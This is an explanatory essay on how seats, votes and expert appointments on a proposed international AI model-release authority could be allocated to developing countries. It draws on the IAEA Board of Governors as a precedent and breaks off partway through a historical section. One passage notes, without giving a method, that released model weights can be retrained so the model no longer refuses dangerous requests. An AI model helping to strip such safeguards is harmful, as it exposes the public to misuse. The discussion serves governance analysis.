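# How developing countries could be represented on an international authority for AI model releases

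## The proposed authority and the three things to be allocated

A release authority is a proposed international body that would decide, or help to decide, whether developers of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) models may publish them for anyone to download. No such body exists. Since 2023, researchers, heads of government and some AI companies have called for international oversight of advanced AI, often comparing it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most of these calls describe what a new body would do, but few describe who would govern it. This omission matters most to developing countries, because every ruling would affect them, yet they host almost none of the leading developers. China is a large exception, though its status as a developing country is disputed.

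At present, a company that has trained a model decides whether to publish it, within the laws of its host state (the state where it has its base) and of the markets where it sells. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. Much of the rest is voluntary. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build in ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The declaration leaves the choice to publish with the company, and a shutdown mechanism that works on the company's own machines can't stop a copy running on someone else's.

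### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

The models at issue are very large neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a question into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers by which the program multiplies are called its weights. Training adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, until the outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes months on specialised chips. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training again. They can also alter the model by training it a little further on their own material.

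Companies offer models to the public in two ways. A developer can host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests over the internet. It can then refuse a dangerous request, cut off a user, fix a fault, or take the model down. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, known as a weight release, and give up all of those controls. A user with modest skill and equipment can often retrain a released model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer may attach a licence that forbids this, but it restrains only people who respect it or whom a court can reach.

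Copies of a model's weights spread quickly. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. An order to withdraw a model has the same limit, because it binds the company that published the files but does not remove copies already downloaded.

The two possible mistakes are therefore unequal. If an authority wrongly refuses a release, it can reverse itself at the next meeting, whereas a wrong approval is permanent. That is a reason to refuse when in doubt, but refusal also does harm, and it harms some more than others. A university in Nairobi or a health ministry in Dhaka that cannot afford a hosted foreign model, or does not want to depend on one, can run a published model on its own machines and adapt it to local languages. Developing countries stand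 to lose from both a reckless release and an over-cautious ban, and there is no particular reason to expect a richer state's government to weigh those risks as they would.

An authority would also have to act before publication or not at all. Besides approving or refusing a release, it could, for example, ask the developer to host the model for six months first, so that faults show up while the company can still correct them.

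### What a release authority might do

The lightest task is to set capability thresholds. The authority would define each threshold and the tests that show whether a model has crossed it. For example, it could rule that nobody may publish the weights of a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. National regulators would apply the thresholds. The authority would meet rarely, and each decision would govern many models, including ones not yet built. A country that helped draft the wording would keep its influence for years, even if it had no laboratory of its own.

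Ruling on individual models is much more work. A developer would submit a model, evaluators would test it, a panel would report, and a board would vote. Each case would involve a technical dossier, probably confidential, and a company pressing for a quick answer. A small state whose foreign ministry has one official for all digital matters could hold a seat on the board and still come to most meetings too unprepared to represent its interests well.

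The third possibility is an appeals body. The host state's regulator would decide first, and the international authority would review the decision only if somebody appealed. Developing countries' influence would then depend on who may appeal. If any state that expects a release to harm it can appeal, a country without a seat on the board can still bring a case. If only developers can appeal, and only against a refusal, the authority will hear almost entirely from those who want to release a model.

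One board could do several of these tasks, and the choice affects how much power a seat gives its holder. Members would never vote on a particular model if the board only set thresholds, and they may have no say over the rules they apply if it only heard appeals.

### The proposals, and what they leave open about seats

The most systematic early treatment is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues. It divides the possible tasks among four institutions: a commission to build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, an advanced AI governance organisation, a partnership to widen access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. The governance organisation, which is the closest of the four to a release authority, would set international standards, help states implement them, and possibly monitor compliance.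 The paper compares what each institution could achieve and the obstacles it would face, but it does not propose a formula for dividing the governance organisation's seats. Because the experts and the rule-makers would sit in separate institutions, a country could have a strong position in one and a weak position in the other.

In a 2025 paper, Haydn Belfield proposes four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time). The first is domestic regulation, under which national regulators would assess risks, approve large training runs in advance, and control the release of models. An International AI Agency, which he likens to the IAEA, would harmonise and monitor the national regimes, but national regulators would still decide on individual models. The IAEA comparison suggests a board of governors but leaves open who would sit on it, because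 the IAEA's formula for choosing governors uses criteria specific to nuclear technology. Belfield's fourth institution, a partnership to develop frontier AI, is for the United States and its allies, so it would exclude most developing countries.

A 2026 blueprint proposes an agency that would not license every model. It would therefore make fewer decisions, and the important one would be where to draw the line between models that need its attention and those that do not.

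Governments entered the discussion in earnest on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement, which Stubb's office published with its list of signatories, contains three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The member states of the United Nations (UN) should explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

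The last verb is modest, since an institution that convenes states brings them together but does not forbid anything. The text also never uses the word "weights", although mandatory testing before deployment would presumably cover publishing them. According to the Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The signatories also do not mention seats or votes in the institution they want explored.

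Press counts of those signatories differ. The launch list has 22 names but represents 20 countries, including Norway, and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission. The Straits Times also counted 20 countries in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, while InfoCom, in *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), reported 22, the number of names. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries besides the Commission, which may reflect a late endorsement or may count Finland twice.

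The number of developing countries among the 20 depends on the definition, which the next section discusses. Kenya and South Africa qualify under any common definition. Six more qualify under some definitions but not others. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye have long been classed as middle-income economies by the World Bank, while Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich but belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus at the UN. The total is therefore between two and eight. None of the 20 is on the UN's list of least developed countries. No Latin American government signed at the launch, and neither did India, Indonesia or Nigeria.

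The Straits Times also described Singapore as the only Asian country on the list, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are on it too. Such classifications would matter on a board with regional quotas, because the region assigned to Kazakhstan or Türkiye would determine which countries it competed with for a seat.

The United States and China are both absent, and Stubb told Politico, as relayed by InfoCom, that he hopes to draw them in. He personally prefers an IAEA-like institution within the UN, but he left the form open so that some governments' reservations about the UN would not sink the initiative. Støre drew the same comparison with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He wants more involvement from the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20, which he sees as more focused places for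 discussion. The choice of forum affects how many developing countries can help write the rules. Nearly every state belongs to the UN, while the G20 includes only a handful of large developing economies and, since 2023, the African Union, and the G7 includes no developing countries. If the rules took shape in the G7 and went to the UN afterwards for approval, most developing countries would receive a finished text.

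A similar narrowing has already happened once. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. The meeting produced the declaration that the ten companies signed, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement as part of its basis and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Five of them had also signed in September. Kenya and South Africa, the two clear developing countries on the earlier list, had not signed. Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, by ABC Color's account, but is not listed as a signatory. The declaration remains open, so more may sign, but companies outnumbered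 states on it by ten to six. The signatories have also undertaken to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which could lead to something more permanent.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's news agency report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues that the EU and the US government could already hold the leading developers to account by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion. This is a strong argument against waiting for an agreement, but such enforcement would not give developing countries a say, because it leaves decisions with the governments that already have power over the developers.

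### Seats, votes and expert appointments

Proposals that do mention developing countries tend to speak of inclusion or a voice, without distinguishing three things that a treaty would have to allocate separately. The first is seats on the board, which states could hold alone or in groups. The second is voting power, which depends on whether every member's vote weighs the same and how large a majority a ruling needs. The third is the advisory role, meaning who appoints the people who test a model and report their findings to the board.

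A country can gain a seat without gaining more votes or more control over the analysis. In November 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, added a twenty-fifth chair to its Executive Board so that sub-Saharan Africa would have three chairs instead of two. Votes on the board depend mostly on each member country's financial quota, so the new chair brought the region no additional votes. The Fund's management still appoints the staff who write the board's analyses. Even so, the chair is useful, because its holder reads the papers, questions the staff and bargains with other directors, and the board settles much of its business without a formal vote.

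Expert appointments would probably matter more on a release authority than they do at the IMF. The board would treat whether a model has crossed a threshold as a question of fact, and few diplomats will feel able to contradict a panel of specialists who say that it has. The people who choose the panel also influence what it looks for. Evaluators might test whether a model's safeguards hold in Swahili or Bengali as well as in English, or whether a cyberattack that a well-defended bank could withstand would bring down a poorer country's payment system. They might equally leave those tests out, and a board member who saw only the final report would have trouble noticing.

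For a country, having a national on an expert panel is a poor substitute for having a vote. A Kenyan scientist on an advisory panel would normally serve in a personal capacity, without instructions from the Kenyan government, and could therefore recommend a release that the government opposed. A government could equally have a vote but no national among the experts, and would then have to take their findings on trust.

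The September statement includes a request that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. This concerns advice, though access to an evaluation is much less than a say in choosing the evaluators. The proposed institution that would convene states concerns who gets a seat. The statement contains nothing about votes, which an institution could do without if it only convened states, but would need if it ruled on releases.

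## Which countries have a claim to a seat, and on what grounds

A treaty that reserved seats for developing countries would have to define which countries qualify. Four tests are in common use. Malawi counts as developing under all four, but China does under only some of them. Some of the tests can also reclassify a country even when very little about it has changed.

### Four tests for a developing country

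On 1 July each year, the World Bank classifies economies as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income, based on national income per person in the previous calendar year. GetMarks' *World Bank Releases FY2026–27*, a page for exam candidates, gives the current upper limits of the first three groups as $1,175, $4,635 and $14,375. If "developing" means anything below high income, about 130 economies qualify.

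The income test is attractive because a government can't simply choose its own income group. But revised statistics can move a country between groups as easily as growth can. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that Jordan rose a group this year because a revision of its accounts found the economy nearly 10% larger than earlier estimates, and that Togo rose mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%. Neither reached the high-income group, but a country that did could lose a reserved seat because of a statistical revision.

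The Group of 77 is a political caucus with more than 130 members, and states join and leave it by choice. Romania joined in 1976, sat with the Latin American members because the group had no European region, and left when it entered the European Union. Mexico left when it joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The caucus has about as many members as the World Bank's low- and middle-income groups combined, but the two lists differ. Chile and Saudi Arabia are high-income members of the caucus, while Mexico and Ukraine are middle-income countries outside it.

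At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a member is a developing country if it declares itself one. Hannes Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that the WTO agreements contain no legal definition of the term. Developing members can claim "special and differential treatment", which gives them longer periods for carrying out agreements, lighter commitments, and help with building capacity.

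Being on the UN's list of least developed countries is the narrowest test. The list has just over forty countries, most of them in Africa. UN experts review it every three years using measures of income, health and education, and vulnerability to shocks.

The table applies the tests to five countries. The income groups come from ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list used by an American accreditor of pharmacy schools. IRI's *Member States of the Group of 77* lists Brazil and China, and an older copy of the membership list on SourceWatch includes the United Arab Emirates.

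| Country | World Bank income group | Group of 77 | Status at the WTO | UN least developed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper middle | On the list, but doesn't consider itself a member | Developing by its own declaration; claims no special treatment in new talks | No |
| India | Lower middle | Member | Developing by its own declaration | No |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Member | Developing by its own declaration | No |
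| Brazil | Upper middle | Member | Developing by its own declaration; agreed in 2019 to begin giving up special treatment in new talks | No |
| Malawi | Low | Member | Least developed | Yes |

Self-declaration would be a poor rule for filling scarce seats. The United Arab Emirates could stand for a developing country's seat, and it has the money and diplomats to win one over Malawi. The list of least developed countries is too narrow, because it leaves out India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. An income ceiling, with a few seats reserved for least developed countries, would probably work better than any of the four tests alone. A treaty could also let a country keep its eligibility until it has been above the ceiling for several years, which would deal with cases like Jordan's.

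### China's double position

China still qualifies under an income ceiling, but its income per person was a little over $13,000 in 2024, so it could cross the high-income threshold within a few years.

China sides with developing countries on many political questions. It has given money to the Group of 77 since 1994, and the caucus issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China". China also sponsored the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But it is a host state too, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have made it a leading source of models with published weights. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "Global Majority" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered economic marginalisation, but has to name China as an exception when it describes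 the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in the West.

Suppose a board has 24 seats and reserves half of them for developing countries. A ruling needs 13 votes, and China and the United States are both certain of a seat.

| | China counts as developing | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries other than China | 11 | 12 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Other states, including the United States | 12 | 11 |
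| Developing countries and China together | 12, a tie | 13, a majority |

Counting China as developing would take a seat from the other developing countries and give it to a richer state, even though it would bring a powerful state into their half. They could then only tie with China's support, whereas if China sat in the other half, its support alone would be enough for them to pass a ruling. If China opposed a ruling, perhaps because a Chinese company wanted to publish the model, the other developing countries would need two votes from the richer states instead of one.

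If China and the United States each get a seat and the remaining 22 are split evenly, the other developing countries again get 11. To hold 12, they need a rule that gives them half of the whole board and puts China in the other half.

China might accept such a rule if it could still call itself a developing country. In September 2025 it announced that it would stop claiming special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. PBS's headline, *China gives up WTO developing country status in face of U.S. tariffs*, overstated the change, since the article quotes a Chinese official as saying that China "will always be a developing country". Li Yihong of China's WTO mission called the decision that of "a major developing country", according to Inquirer's *WTO says end of China's special status aids fair trade*. China also kept the special provisions in its accession agreement, according to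 Kanth (2025) in *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*. The United States has long objected to China's developing-country status because China has the world's second-largest economy.

A release treaty could separate status from benefits in the same way. China would still call itself a developing country but would not stand for the seats reserved for developing countries. It would lose little, because any workable board would have to include it anyway.

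### Sovereign equality

Being a developing country makes a state eligible for a reserved seat but doesn't justify giving it one. Governments and scholars rely on five main grounds, the oldest of which is that states are equal in law. The UN Charter makes the sovereign equality of members its first principle, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If no state has authority over another, no state should have to obey rulings from a body in which it has a lower standing than other states.

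This ground favours small states, most of which are developing. The United Nations' *Groups of Member States* lists 53 states in the African group, 53 in the Asia-Pacific group and 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, compared with 28 in the Western European and Others group and 23 in the Eastern European group.

Equality in law can't determine which states get a seat, though, because a board with more than 190 governors could hardly question an evaluator about a test result. States also often consent to unequal boards, as IMF members do. A defender of sovereign equality can reply that it gives every state the right to vote and stand in board elections, with seats rotating among states. That preserves the principle but makes it much weaker. If Africa had three elected seats with two-year terms, and every state in its group took a turn, each would serve about once in 35 years, and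 a state such as Malawi might wait through a dozen generations of models for its turn.

### Being affected by the decision

Many supporters of democracy find it obvious that people should have a share in making decisions that affect their interests. Published model weights spread worldwide, and a criminal who uses them can reach victims in other countries. By this argument from effects, people almost everywhere have a claim to a say in whether a company publishes its weights.

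Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, calls for countries without frontier laboratories to have a formal voice. He focuses on Africa and the wider Global South, where most countries use frontier models but don't make them. These countries may still bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost work, and their regulators have fewer means of responding.

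The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He noted that an electorate can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because that vote would itself need an electorate. Including everyone affected doesn't solve the problem, because who is affected depends on what the electorate decides, so nobody could list the voters until after the vote. For example, if an authority approves a dangerous model, the people it later harms are affected, but if the authority refuses, those people are unharmed and others lose a useful tool.

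Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. Since no one could run such a system, he also considered substitutes, including limits on what a state may do to outsiders and compensation for those it harms. A worldwide electorate is less absurd for weight releases than for most decisions, because publishing a very capable model could affect people worldwide.

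Critics deny that being affected by a decision is enough to justify a say in it. Robert Nozick gave the classic counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them gets a vote. David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that a group also needs some mutual trust to govern itself well, and that a worldwide electorate would have little. One could therefore accept that Malawi's interests count and still leave the decision to others.

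The marriage example works because the woman has the right to choose whom she marries. A developer has no comparable right to expose strangers to a new means of attack, so the analogy fails for the releases that would worry an authority most. The milder position, that others should take Malawi's interests into account, roughly describes the current arrangement, and Malawi cannot check whether anyone does so.

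The argument from effects gives nearly every state a claim to a seat, but it doesn't rank those claims. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. But nobody has measured the stakes here, and Ohemeng-Boamah's claim about disproportionate risk, though a reasonable conjecture, comes with no figures. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, which should limit their exposure to online fraud but not to an engineered disease. Rich countries have more systems to attack, but also more money to repair them. The argument is therefore a strong reason to give poor countries some seats, but it offers little help in deciding how many.

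### Being needed for compliance

A ban on publishing a model can fail because of a single state. Suppose the authority refuses a release by an American company, and the United States enforces the ruling. A company in a state outside the treaty then trains an equally capable model and publishes it. People everywhere, including Americans, can download the second model. The first company has lost some business, and the ban has only delayed the public release of a model this capable.

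A refused model can also spread through a country with no AI industry. A thief or disgruntled employee could copy the weights to a server in a country whose government ignores takedown requests, and they would spread from there. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, makes the general point that rules made by one country or region can't easily constrain AI, yet no country can escape its effects.

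The chance of failure grows quickly with the number of states that could break a ban. If there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the ban has a 59% chance of holding. With ten such states, the chance falls to 35%. These percentages are only illustrative, but this is why a release authority needs almost every capable state as a member.

To get from there to a seat, we must also assume that states comply more readily with rulings they helped to make. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, gives one reason to believe this. It compares the race to build frontier AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but anyone who loses faith in the others will leave to catch a hare,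 and the stag escapes. The hunters need assurance that the others will stay, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma do better by defecting whatever the others do. A seat could provide some of that assurance, because its holder would see the evidence behind each ruling and hear how other states were enforcing it.

It is less certain that weight releases are a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back as long as the others do. A government that wants foreign firms to build on its country's models may gain by allowing the weights to be published even when every rival holds back. A seat on the authority would do little to change that government's decision.

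If seats go to the countries whose compliance the authority most needs, the United States and China have the strongest claims, followed by the few other countries with serious developers, such as France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. India and Brazil could join them. Malawi's claim on this ground is weak. It could shelter a stolen model, but so could nearly any state, and that is a better reason to get every state to sign the treaty than to give Malawi a seat on the board.

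Granting seats on this ground rewards states for being able to do damage. A government might even tolerate a reckless developer to improve its bargaining position. The treaty could reduce that temptation by taking away the seat of any state that allowed a banned release. But China and the United States are among the states the authority most needs, so the threat of expulsion would be less credible against them than against less important members.

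### Contributing money or technology

An authority would need money, computing power, skilled evaluators and access to unreleased models. Those who supply these things can reasonably ask to supervise their use, and may stop supplying them if refused. The IAEA partly follows this reasoning when it designates governors from technically advanced members (see the next section).

Which countries benefit depends on which contributions the treaty counts. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite. The United States leads in data centres, with almost half the world's total. Counting money would favour the United Arab Emirates. India might earn a place through its engineers, but Malawi would gain nothing on any of these measures.

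Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which countries with more resources gain more influence over the rules, then use it to protect their lead. Giving seats to contributors would write that cycle into a treaty. A release board would be especially vulnerable to it because the largest contributors would often be ruling on their own companies or those companies' rivals.

Donors can reply that an authority without computers cannot protect anyone. The sensible response is to cap donors' seats well below half and to count contributions that poorer countries can make, such as specialists who can test models in Hausa or Bengali. It is also hard to tell which country a contribution came from. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. A Nigerian engineer who files a patent in California adds to the American total, though Nigeria may have paid for much of her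 education.

### Population

If every person matters equally, and governments sit on a board on behalf of their people, then a government that represents more people should have more say. India has about 1.46 billion people and China about 1.42 billion, out of about 8.2 billion worldwide. If a 24-seat board were divided strictly by population, each seat would represent about 340 million people. India and China would get four seats each, Brazil would be entitled to a little over half a seat, and Malawi to about a fifteenth of one.

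Allocating seats by population would greatly help developing countries as a group but do almost nothing for most of them individually. It also assumes that governments speak for their people, and many don't. A critic could fairly ask why an unelected government should gain influence from the size of a population it doesn't consult. But if the authority left those people out of the count, it would ignore them as their own government already does. A treaty can reduce the disadvantage to small states by grouping them or by using population to weight votes instead of allocating seats, as a later section discusses.

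None of the five grounds is enough to fill a board alone. Compliance and contribution justify designated seats, mostly for states that would have influence anyway. Malawi's case rests on sovereign equality and on being affected. Those two grounds justify a block of elected seats large enough to influence decisions, but they don't determine which poor country should hold a seat at a given time, so elections and rotation have to settle that.

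### Whether states are the right unit

The arguments from population and from effects are about people, and only indirectly about governments. A minister in New Delhi may have more in common with a minister in Paris than with a farmer in Bihar. Some theorists would therefore bypass governments and choose ordinary people by lot. Landemore's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* gives the principle as "one person, one lottery ticket". A large enough assembly chosen this way contains every group roughly in proportion to its numbers.

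Landemore first called for a worldwide process on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Sorota and Tang. Her August 2026 plan, set out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, has three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, and would produce a draft "constitution" within months. Online groups of people would then debate and correct the draft, with AI systems facilitating. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The UN would be the natural convener. The result would carry weight through reputation and repeated use, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, but no court would enforce it.

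Parts of this approach have been tried before. Landemore cites a forum that Meta ran in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries. In 2021, a global assembly of 100 people chosen by lot wrote a declaration on the planet's future. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) concedes that the declaration had no effect, blames politicians for this, and notes that a later study documented problems with the assembly.

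The lottery would be a large improvement for developing countries in one respect, because seats would roughly follow population. A random draw of 100 people from the whole world would include, on average, about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 14 people from the least developed countries. Whether any single small country was represented would depend on luck. About three in four draws of 100 people would include no Malawian, compared with about one in fifteen draws of 1,000.

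The chatbot tier is much less representative. It would consult people who already use these products, and most people in low-income countries are offline. Landemore admits that such a document would have limited legitimacy, but replies that many respected constitutions began by excluding women. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. A model that summarised Kenyan and Indonesian answers might skew them towards its own values. Reporting results by region, as she suggests, would help show real disagreements but would not remove that bias. The later tiers are supposed to correct it, but their debate would start from the companies' draft. In their September essay, Landemore and Tang call for an assembly independent of both laboratories and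 governments, which is hard to reconcile with a first tier that runs on the laboratories' own products.

Other critics object to choosing by lot at all. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of Landemore's book, argues that removing politicians would also disempower the voters who can now choose them. That is a serious objection to replacing a parliament, but it has less force here because voters don't elect the governors of international agencies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* urges scholars to pay less attention to short-lived assemblies and more to enduring democratic publics. This criticism applies better to a release authority, which would rule on new models for years. An assembly that had met for a few weekends would no longer exist when a company tested the limits of what the assembly had written.

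Another difficulty is that an emergency may leave little time for deliberation, as *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts. The post suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do and later review whether they acted legitimately. On a release authority, citizens could decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for open access, which is a question of values, and leave others to test and rule on particular models.

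However, an assembly chosen by lot could not take over the states' seats, because its members could not order a company to keep its weights private. Landemore expects that states that refuse to take part will lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies. These penalties would hurt Brazil far more than the United States, whose firms design most of the chips.

Several campaigners want a citizens' assembly to sit alongside governments. Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies included in international AI governance, including the UN's AI dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly that organisers were already setting up, with climate as its first subject. Democracy Without Borders and Democracy International want permanent arrangements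 for such assemblies within the UN. The Orbital's *Global Citizens' Assemblies Should Be Embedded in the UN System* explains that they would use Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto there.

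## Seats by technical advancement and region: the IAEA Board of Governors

The founders of the IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1950s. A few countries had nearly all the nuclear technology, many others wanted it or feared it, and a board small enough to work effectively could not seat everyone. The founders reserved some seats for technically advanced countries and let the whole membership elect the rest. Stubb and Støre both cite the IAEA as a model, so how developing countries have fared under this formula is a fair guide to what they could expect from an AI authority that copied it.

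The agency has two governing bodies. The General Conference includes every member state and meets once a year. It had 182 members in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing. It approves inspection agreements, appoints the director general with the Conference's consent, and can demand explanations from a government, as it did from Iran in 2024 over traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

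### Filling the 35 seats

Each June the outgoing Board designates 13 members for the coming year. It starts with the ten countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials" (source materials are chiefly uranium). The IAEA's statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced country from each area that has none of the ten. Three areas currently need an addition, which brings the total to 13. The Board can designate the same country every year without limit.

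The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, choosing eleven each September. The statute ties 20 of these seats to particular areas. One of the remaining two moves among three areas (the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East), and the other moves among Africa and the first two of those areas. An elected member has to leave the Board before it can stand again. In practice, the states in each area usually agree whose turn it is, and the Conference confirms their choice.

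The table's information on designated seats comes from the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), and its information on elected seats comes from the history of the Board in Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026).

| Area | Designated | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America | 1 | 5 |
| Africa | 1 | 4 |
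| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 2 | 1 |
| Floating | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

Developing countries are fairly well represented on the Board. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) and Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) together list the 22 elected members for 2026–27, 13 of which belong to the Group of 77. The designated members for Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia raise the number to 16, or 17 with China, which is one short of a majority. (Defining developing countries by income instead would remove Chile, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and add Mexico.) Most of these seats are elected. Even with China, developing countries hold only four of the 13 designated seats.

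### What "most advanced" means in practice

India has had a designated seat since the first Board in 1957. Latin America's designated seat went to Brazil in 1957, to Argentina in 1963 and to Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country sat on the Board as an elected member. In September 2026 the Conference elected Brazil, so Argentina presumably has the designated seat now. The two governments appear to share the seat, with whichever holds it counted as "most advanced", since their nuclear programmes are unlikely to keep overtaking each other.

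South Africa held Africa's designated seat for the first twenty years, under a white minority government that most other African members regarded as illegitimate. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, and South Africa regained the seat only after apartheid ended. A region can therefore have a guaranteed seat but be represented by a country that its other members would not choose.

The clause also helps only one country in each area. Pakistan is in the same area as India, so it can't get a designated seat unless the Board ranks it among the ten most advanced countries in the world. The same is true of Ukraine, which is in the same area as Russia. In 1994 Ukraine's governor told the Board that the country had 14 operating nuclear power plants and ranked seventh or eighth in the world for nuclear generation, according to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). By that measure it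 belonged in the ten. South Korea had a similar complaint. A 1995 proposal would have added two designated seats, with an informal understanding that Ukraine and South Korea would fill them, but neither country got one.

Nobody outside the Board can easily check who the ten are. According to Mayhew, 1957 was the only year in which the Board stated which designated members qualified worldwide and which qualified through their area. The table shows that North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the Far East have nine designated members between them, so the tenth must come from one of the other four areas and is most likely India. In 1995 a group of member states discussed whether to define "advanced" more exactly but could not agree. It recommended that the Board keep designating members in alphabetical order for the time being.

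The outgoing Board chooses the designated members, so they take part in choosing themselves. An American delegate remarked in 1969 that the Board already had 11 permanent members in all but name, and Iran complained in 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". France had answered such criticism in 1994 by pointing out that any member state can object to a designation, but objectors have few grounds when the test concerns only technology. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate Ukraine's territorial integrity, yet acknowledged that the designation followed the statute. A release authority with the same clause would seat a host state year after year, even if that state had let its companies ignore a ruling. Any condition about conduct would have to be in the treaty from the start.

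### The bargain of 1956

In August 1955 the United States circulated a draft statute that proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for suppliers of technical assistance and nuclear material and only six for elected members. Israel commented that no major international organisation used so tortuous a method to choose its governing body. Twelve states then met in Washington to revise the draft. South Africa was the only African state, and the others were Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

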